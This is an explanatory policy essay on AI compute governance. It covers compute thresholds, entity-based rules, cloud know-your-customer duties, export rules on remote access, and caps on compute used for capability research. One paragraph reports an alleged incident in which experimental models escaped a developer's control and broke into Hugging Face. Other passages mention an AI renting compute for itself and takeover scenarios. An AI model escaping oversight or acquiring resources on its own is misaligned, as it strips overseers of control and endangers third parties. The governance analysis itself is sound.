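DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics took about 100,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the underlying DeepSeek-V3. That added less than 4 percent to the computation used, and the total stayed well below 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning, which closes an obvious loophole, but counting it makes little difference when such a small amount of computation can improve a model so much. It could matter more at companies that now use a lot of computation for this stage.

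Inference is a harder problem because developers can improve a model's answers after training by using more computation. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a version of OpenAI's o3 on abstract visual puzzles. With the same training, the model scored 75.7 percent on a modest budget and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computation. The improvement was expensive, but someone with a single important problem might be willing to pay for it.

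By the first two steps of the 6ND formula, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 2 × 405 billion, or 8 × 10^11, FLOP to write one token. Writing a thousand different answers of a thousand tokens each would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, the equivalent of half an hour on one H100. If a computer can check which answer is right, the user gets the best of a thousand attempts for about a dollar.

Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act and the revoked US order impose no duties on inference. He argues that a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. He doesn't show that repeated attempts can replace that much training for models in general, and the o3 result suggests that returns diminish quickly on some tasks. Like self-generated training data, repeated attempts help most when a computer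 can check the answers, so they would help someone breaking into a computer system more than someone designing a biological virus.

Ansari still considers thresholds useful for initial screening, as does most of the literature he reviews. The evidence so far supports Hooker's view that a fixed amount of training compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, and the mismatch is growing. Her prediction that thresholds will fail is harder to accept for laws such as SB 53, which use them to decide who must publish and report, because a company that trains with 10^27 FLOP can't easily make it look as if it used 10^25.

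### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose placing duties on the largest AI developers as companies, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. They give $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. Many risks, they argue, don't come from a single model. A company may have poor security, use unreleased models to automate its own research, or combine several models into a product that is more capable than any of them. Bank regulation is a rough precedent, since governments supervise the institution and not just each loan.

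A spending test also avoids most of the counting problems above. It doesn't matter whether a company's progress came from training, reinforcement learning or inference, provided that the company pays for all three. A developer couldn't escape its duties by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Spending is a crude measure in other ways. A spending threshold might regulate a company that spends billions on models that choose advertisements and never builds anything dangerous, while placing no duties on a small team that distilled a capable model for a few million dollars. Accountants also have to decide which spending counts. The FRONTIER Act would include money spent on security and evaluation, so a company could move into a stricter tier by spending more on safety.

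Most recent American rules and proposals use both kinds of trigger. The FRONTIER Act starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two tiers based on a developer's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits, and very large ones must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. The figures include affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid a tier by splitting up a business.

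Anthropic's framework combines the tests differently. It would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of combination affects who is covered.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Spending over $1 billion a year |
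|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $100 million spending | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Research company: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $3 billion spending | Yes, once its model is on the EU market | Basic duties only | Basic duties only | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising company: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $50 billion revenue, $4 billion spending | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leading developer: 10^27 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | Yes | Full duties | Top tier | Yes | Yes |

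The research company is the most worrying case because it has a very large model, plenty of money and no customers who might notice a problem. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would give it only the basic duties, because their higher tiers require revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully, because a company needs to meet only one of the framework's two financial tests. If the FRONTIER Act also required revenue or AI spending, rather than both, the company would fall into the higher tier. That change would also bring in companies with high revenue and little AI spending, unless Congress raised the revenue threshold.

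### Amodei, Sacks and 10^25

In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued publicly over the choice of threshold. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airplanes and called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Under his proposal, the government could block models that presented unacceptable risks. Anthropic published a framework with the essay that set the threshold at 10^25. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* immediately predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

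After Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, Sacks argued that its computation threshold was too low. "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" he asked on X, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on November 30, after Amodei appealed again for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, he argued that small companies would struggle with costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb.

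Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer the frontier. By mid-2025 more than 30 models had exceeded it, and that much computation costs perhaps $14 million, so a rule that used this number alone would apply to many start-ups.

But Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet "both of the following criteria", the computing threshold and the test of revenue or spending. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's short summary of the proposal, attaches the same conditions. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt no matter how large a model it trained. The reports of Sacks's objection in EconoTimes and 24/7 Wall St. mention only the 10^25 figure. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the October bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety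 Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If the bill carries over the financial conditions, the objection fails for small companies.

Sacks has a better argument about what will happen "eventually." As training gets cheaper, almost any serious software company will be able to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so which companies are regulated will depend almost entirely on the financial test. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, but not for the growth of the AI industry. Depending on what counts as revenue from AI, an established software company that adds AI features to its products and trains its own modest model could end up with the same duties as Anthropic. The framework's annual review of the criteria could correct this if the reviewing agency had the power to raise them.

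Sacks uses the threshold to identify frontier models, so he thinks it should rise as the largest models grow. Anthropic bases its figure on how much training computation it thinks a potentially dangerous model requires. It expects that amount to fall over time, and if it does, Anthropic would consider a threshold based on capabilities.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability. Liability needs no compute threshold, because a developer of any size can be sued for the harm its product causes. But it works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has and pays only after people have been hurt.

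Some safety advocates criticized Anthropic's bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later promised to revise the part of the bill that would override state laws. Neither of Hashim's objections concerns the threshold. Even a developer far above 10^25 FLOP would face little scrutiny if it could choose an undemanding evaluator.

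## Duties on companies that sell or rent computing power

Most of the laws and proposals above rely on developers to report how much they compute and what they spend. The companies that rent them chips could check those reports. A compute provider knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer has and for how many hours, because it needs these facts to send a bill. It can collect this information, and cut the customer off, without opening the customer's data.

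Renting out computing power also preserves more control than selling chips does. Nobody can recall an exported chip, but a provider can restrict or stop access to rented computing power at any time, as Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*.

### Know your customer

A know-your-customer duty, best known from banking, legally requires a company to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose one for compute providers, covering customers who buy enough computation to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. To measure this, the provider would convert the chip-hours on its bills into operations. Some customers buy computing power gradually, so the provider would have to start its checks before they reached the threshold.

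The customer would supply proof of incorporation, identify its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it), and say in general terms how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would check the answers against government registers, look into anyone the customer sublet to, and watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and an order for far more computing power than today's best models needed. Egan and Heim also want providers to confirm that each customer is a legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself.

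The history of banking shows that such duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file far more reports, but it also led to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split large sums into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Other customers hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim pointed to a new federal rule that would make companies disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule.

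Checking bank customers is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. A scheme for compute providers should cost far less, because only a handful of models were as large as GPT-4 when they wrote. Many more models are that large now, so the cost depends on whether the government raises the threshold.

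Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. They expected that under a ban, American companies would lose business and China would concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere. They suggested requiring a license only when a customer on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organizations, wanted computing power above the threshold.

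### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would have providers do more than check identities. They describe four roles:

- A securer protects the customer's models and data from thieves, for example with guards, firewalls and up-to-date hardware.
- A record keeper stores information about customers and their usage, so that investigators can trace who trained a model after an accident.
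- A verifier checks whether a customer's use of the chips matches what the customer has reported.
- An enforcer refuses or withdraws service when a customer breaks the rules.

A provider could verify that a customer who claims to be training several small models is not training one large model that it must report. A provider acting as enforcer could withhold the chips for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

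Providers already keep usage records for billing and suspend customers who break their terms of service. Heim and colleagues judge that providers' usual security can stop opportunistic attackers, but not persistent experts with ample resources.

Enforcement is the most serious step, because a developer that loses access to chips may go out of business. Heim and colleagues advise separating it from verification, so a provider that finds a violation would not necessarily have to cut off the customer itself. The provider could refer the case to a regulator, whose decision the customer could challenge.

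The table shows what a provider could learn about a customer, drawing mainly on Heim and colleagues.

| Fact about the customer | Can the provider observe it? |
|---|---|
| Legal identity and owners | Usually, if it asks and checks, though shell companies can hide the owners |
| Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | Yes, from the order |
| Total computation | Approximately, from chip-hours |
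| Whether the chips are training a large model or serving users | Probably, from patterns of use that a customer might try to disguise |
| Chips rented from other providers | No, unless the providers share records |
| Who uses chips that the customer sublets | Only if the customer reveals it |
| What data a model learns from | No, without access to the customer's code or data |
| Whether the developer ran a particular safety test | No, without the same access |
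| What the finished model is for | Only what the customer says |

Providers can therefore help much more with duties based on the amount of computation or the user's identity than with duties based on purpose.

### The customer rule proposed in January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal carried out President Trump's January 2021 order and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include those above a threshold, since an American developer can also build a dangerous model.

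Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected a final rule before the end of that year, but the department did not issue one. Trump revoked Biden's order but left his own 2021 order in place. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still calls the lack of oversight of cloud computing a "glaring gap", even though both administrations had proposed customer checks.

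The article gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted NVIDIA chips through Amazon's cloud service. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Identity checks would probably have shown Amazon who its customer was, but would not have made the rental illegal, because US export controls did not generally cover remote use.

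### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this exception on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export advanced AI chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same requirement covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of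 these places. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data center later starts to provide that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator may need a license for the change of use. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking who owns its customers.

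Computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

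This is far below the thresholds in the AI laws. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to complete 10^25 FLOP and about ten years to complete 10^26. Like the old export limits on computers, the threshold measures speed rather than an amount of computation, so it applies whether the customer trains a model or runs one.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. After that they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19.

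The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with someone other than the intended customer. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting.

A deal in Norway shows why the rule takes parent companies into account. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the British company Nscale rented the chips to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance, and that Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US stock market listing. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 2,000 of them together have six times the threshold.

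Nscale might still not need a license, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that selects videos for a social media feed. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, but it also develops AI models that compete with American ones. The same chips can do both jobs, so the exemption depends on the purpose of the computation, which is hard for a data center to check.

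### Objections to the rule, and a bill in Congress

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the bureau published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries, and asks how much of the problem better enforcement of the existing rules could have solved. The evidence on smuggling partly supports both sides. Malaysia's trade figures suggest that restricted servers passed through the country, but smugglers were already breaking the law, and a new license requirement works only if someone catches those who ignore it. The case for the remote-access part of the rule is stronger, because better enforcement could not have stopped rentals that were legal.

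The rule will also impose costs on data centers with no Chinese customers. An unnamed industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) said Thai operators would have to find out who owned each customer and whether it passed its capacity on to others. The source expected higher costs, possible delays and an advantage for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could use the exemption for American companies. These predictions come from a single source in an affected industry, but the advantage follows from the text of the rule.

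Morrison Foerster adds that some of the bureau's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are "contestable". That question may matter a lot, because data centers signed those contracts when the bureau's published advice was that cloud computing was not an export.

The rule also covers only the movement and use of exported chips, so the new license requirement does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents access over the internet to a chip in an American data center. The customer rule proposed in 2024 would have required American providers to identify such customers but not to refuse them service.

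Congress could close this gap by regulating remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would require foreign entities to get a license before using controlled technology through a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*), and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it with the Senate Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee (WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

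### A start-up with 10,000 chips

Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 H100s for three months. At $2 an hour for each chip, it pays about $43 million. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips will complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the provider can calculate from the contract before the start-up uses them. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the start-up would have to go through the checks Egan and Heim propose. These shouldn't be very burdensome, because the start-up's bank will already have asked for most of the same documents.

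The provider can't work out from the contract how many models the start-up will train. A single model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the European Union's threshold, but thirty models trained with 10^24 FLOP each would be below it. The start-up might also train no models and use the chips to answer customers' questions. A regulator could use the provider's records to find out whom to ask, and later to help check whether the answer was true.

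Whether an arrangement needs a license under the November rule could depend more on who owns the start-up than on how much computing power is involved. Ten thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the rule's threshold. If the data center is in Norway and the start-up's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, the arrangement needs a license unless an exemption applies. The rule doesn't require a license if the parent is in Oslo, even for exactly the same model.

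### A buyer who splits the order

Suppose providers must report any customer who uses 10^26 FLOP, and a buyer wants to train a model with that much. The buyer could hire four providers in turn, train for a few months with each and carry the unfinished model to the next. Each provider would record only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The buyer wouldn't need a fast connection between the sites, because the data would fit on a handful of hard drives. The parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, and the other data needed to resume training take up a few times more.

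Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch buyers who split a job among several of them. US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, they note, so they ask the government to publish guidance. It might be simpler for each provider to report to the government, which could add up the figures. The reporting threshold would then have to be much lower than the amount the government cared about. To detect a job split among ten providers, for example, the government would need reports on every customer above 10^25 FLOP. It would also have to recognize when customers with different names had the same owner.

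Customers could also avoid the November rule's threshold by splitting their rentals. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unrelated data centers and stay just below the threshold at every one. Those 7,000 chips could complete almost 10^26 FLOP in a year if slow connections between the sites did not delay the work. The bureau adds together "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. That description clearly covers one operator's connected sites, but it is less clear whether it covers sites linked only by a customer using a method such as DiLoCo to train one model across them.

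### A developer with no provider

The provider model is weakest when a developer owns its data centers, as Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, does. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that the company plans to install 660,000 more AI chips during 2026, which would bring its total close to 1.44 million. Because no outside cloud company bills for the use of those chips, no outsider has a record of the hours used.

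Developers that belong to companies with large stocks of their own chips do a large share of the most advanced work. Epoch AI estimates that three of them, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, account for about half of the computing power that the five leading developers use.

Heim and colleagues say that a technology company should not escape the duties by calling its use internal. A law could easily prevent this by treating the company as its own provider. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and relying on providers is useful mainly because their records are independent of the user. A cloud division might keep honest records on a laboratory in the same company, but it would have no commercial reason to report the laboratory and strong reasons not to cut off its access.

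A regulator could get some of the same information from chip sellers and electricity suppliers. Their records would show if a developer that claimed to have 10,000 chips really had 100,000, but not whether it had used them that year to train one model or to serve a hundred million users. For companies like SpaceXAI, duties on providers can therefore support duties on developers but can't replace them.

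### Control of computing power as market power

All these schemes rely on having few providers, because a regulator can supervise a handful of cloud companies more easily than thousands. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, regards this concentration as the problem. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West argue that dependence on a few suppliers of computing power determines who can build large AI models and on what terms. They discuss separating cloud businesses from other parts of the industry.

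Cloud companies also compete with or invest in some of their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and develops competing models. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in AI developers that use their cloud services. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, reported that such partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud service, and that some gave the cloud company access to sensitive technical and business information.

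A know-your-customer duty could add to what a provider knows about customers that are also its rivals. The provider already knows the size of a rival's order, and an order for 50,000 chips reveals roughly how large the rival's next model will be. The duty would give the provider a legal reason to ask what the chips were for, which would reveal more. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because the measures would apply only to the largest providers and customers. But those are the companies that compete to build the most advanced models, so the small number of affected customers is not very reassuring.

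The largest developers can protect themselves to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several providers, and a customer that fills a whole data center can bargain over the terms. Start-ups have less choice. The five largest owners of AI chips have increased their share since early 2024, which makes AI Now's concern about concentration more pressing.

### Leaving a provider under the EU Data Act

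The EU Data Act tries to weaken cloud companies' hold on their customers by making it easier to leave. Since September 2025, a customer has been able to switch with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge only what the move costs them. From that date, they may not charge for switching, including for moving the customer's data out.

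These rules should help a company whose records and software have built up on one cloud service over many years. They will do less for an AI developer. The 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would take up about 60 terabytes as plain text. Even at nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price before the act, moving them would cost less than $6,000, compared with tens of millions for a training run. The developer's main difficulty is finding another provider with thousands of available chips. The act also exempts services that are mostly custom-built from some of the switching duties, including the ban on charges, and a cluster designed for a single AI developer may qualify for this exemption.

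The Data Act does not require any provider to accept a new customer, so a right to take data elsewhere is a poor substitute for a right to computing power.

### Cloud companies and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act places stricter duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The act can cover cloud computing, but it normally identifies gatekeepers partly by counting users, a test designed for consumer services such as app stores. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the numerical tests. It aimed to decide by late 2026. A third investigation, with a target of 18 months, concerns whether the act's duties suit cloud computing.

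One of those duties bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that business customers generate on its service to compete with them. If it applied to cloud services, it would directly address the conflict of interest, because a provider could not pass what it learned from a rival's usage to its own AI developers.

The act would do less for a start-up that can't get chips. Its requirement to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services. Designation alone would not stop a cloud provider from reserving its newest chips for its own models or for a developer it had invested in. The Commission could use the third investigation to propose duties that fit computing power better.

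### Screening customers and serving them fairly

A duty to screen customers can conflict with a duty to serve them. Banks have often closed the accounts of whole groups, such as charities working in war zones, because checking them cost more than they brought in. Compute providers could also turn away whole groups of customers if they faced fines for serving the wrong company. Many honest start-ups are young and have foreign investors and unclear funding, so they would match several of Egan and Heim's warning signs.

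The law could require a provider to give a reason when it turns away a customer who has passed the checks and, except in an emergency, to give notice before cutting off an existing customer. An outside body could hear appeals. The provider could also keep the staff who check customers separate from those who build its own models, much as investment banks separate advisers who know about a planned merger from the traders who could profit from it.

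A fair-access rule would not increase the supply of chips. When there are too few, a provider has to turn some customers away, so the rule would need to specify which reasons for refusal are acceptable. A regulator could easily check whether a provider allocated chips by price or order of arrival. Favoring customers who test their models carefully would do more for safety, but it would also give the provider a plausible excuse for refusing a competitor.

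## Reporting and limiting what computing power is used for

A compute provider can count a developer's chip-hours, but it usually can't tell how many of them went into building a better model. In 2026 several groups proposed requiring developers to report that number, and some also proposed limiting it. Their proposals concern compute allocation, which is how a company divides its computing power among purposes such as research, safety work and serving customers.

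A disclosure rule would make a developer with the equivalent of a million H100 chips publish how much of that computing power it used for research and how much for answering customers' questions. The developer could still divide it however it liked. A cap on the share used for one purpose might allow 15 percent for capability research, which aims to make AI more capable. The developer could then use 150,000 H100-equivalents for that research, or 300,000 if it doubled its stock of chips. An absolute cap would stay the same however many chips the developer bought. Most proposed absolute caps limit the computation in a single training run, so a company could do any number of runs below the limit.

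### Research that happens before release

Many duties in existing AI laws begin when a company releases a model. By 2026 the leading companies were using unreleased models for AI research, which those duties mostly don't cover. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

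Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on its successor, a company could build several generations of models before outsiders see any of them.

Models can also do damage before release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging it had failed to secure its tests of experimental models that summer. He said the models had escaped the company's control and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

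Rules about single training runs can miss much of the research done by AI agents, which may run thousands of small experiments that each use far less than 10^25 FLOP. To regulate this research, governments would have to look at the total computing power a company uses for it.

### Five steps from chips to a public report

The most detailed plan for doing this is Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the plan.

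The developer first logs every job its chips run, including the type of chip and the chip-hours used. Entries for research jobs also include the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. Entries for customer requests include the account, the model and the number of tokens, plus the transcript unless the developer has promised the customer not to keep it. In an invented sample log, one research job uses 96,000 chip-hours on GB200 chips.

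Next the developer converts these hours into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalent hours = chip-hours × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)

A GB200 is an NVIDIA module with two AI chips. Each chip can perform about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 trillion for an H100, so one hour on a GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-hours. The sample job's 96,000 chip-hours therefore equal about 243,000 H100-hours. If the log had counted modules instead of chips, the right figure would be twice as high. At 40 percent of full speed, the job would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the European Union's threshold.

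The conversion depends on which speed the developer uses. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses processing performance, which Dean considers most relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Even two measures of arithmetic speed can give very different figures for the share of computing power used for research. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers on 100,000 of the newer chips. Measured by 16-bit speed, research uses 28 percent of its computing power. But the newer chips can also work on 4-bit numbers, at about 10,000 trillion operations per second, while the H100 reaches only 1,979 trillion in its fastest format, 8-bit. If the company rated each chip by its fastest format, the research share would fall to 17 percent,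 even though each chip was still doing the same work. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least reveal this choice.

In the third step, AI software and people would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That covers training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, and running AI agents that help with either. The company would also estimate how much of its computing power was idle.

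A rule about what computing power is used for depends more on data than a rule about how much is used. An official can check a FLOP count without knowing what data a model was trained on, but can hardly tell a safety experiment from other research without seeing the code and datasets.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after it moves computing power away from capability research.

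| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer conversations that end up in training count toward capabilities, so the total under that heading falls from 66 percent to 20.

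The company would then publish its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research, chosen so that larger projects are more likely to appear. If mislabeled projects used a fraction f of the computing power in that category, the chance that at least one would appear in the sample is 1 − (1 − f)^30. This is 96 percent when f is a tenth, but only 45 percent when f is a fiftieth. Over a year of reports, a mislabeled project would almost certainly appear even at the smaller fraction, though somebody would still have to recognize it from the description.

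Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If they mean 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a developer that reported using 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other limit on AI research needs something like such disclosures. For example, a company forbidden to use its newest model for research could break the rule by running the model on unmonitored chips. Lifland and most of the other people who have worked out these proposals in detail belong to the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

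### What a 15 percent cap might achieve

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (their term for runaway AI self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable system. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

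A percentage cap on computing power for capability research would become less effective as a company added chips. Lowering the share from 66 to 15 percent would cut that computing power by a factor of 4.4. But if the company's total computing power doubled every seven months, as Epoch AI finds the world's has, the amount used for capability research would return to its old level after about 15 months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to prevent that.

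A waiting period instead forbids developers from using a new model for AI research until some months after they have trained it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), the usernames of Lifland and Dean, find a cap on compute for AI R&D about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period matters more later, when AI does most of the research.

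### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with both limits, on December 7, 2026. Bonta is one of its sponsors. The legislature has not yet considered the bill. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature begins its main work on January 4.

SB 27 would cover "very large frontier developers", according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). These are developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have spent over $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including computing power and staff. The definition has no revenue test, so a rich research company with no customers would have the full set of duties. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

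These developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also cover what the models can do and include staff surveys on how much AI helps with the work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the reports as subject to independent verification, but Lifland and colleagues point out that this requirement would not start until October 2028.

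From April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a developer may use for frontier AI research and development. From the same day, a developer would also have to wait a set time after the last change to a model's parameters before using it to automate frontier AI research. During the wait, the developer could test the model, train it further, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, and its effect depends mostly on those two numbers.

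The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027 it could also set other limits on computing power, require companies to use a minimum share of it for reducing risks, and delay or restrict their internal use of models that automate AI research. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) thinks the bill could even lead to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance.

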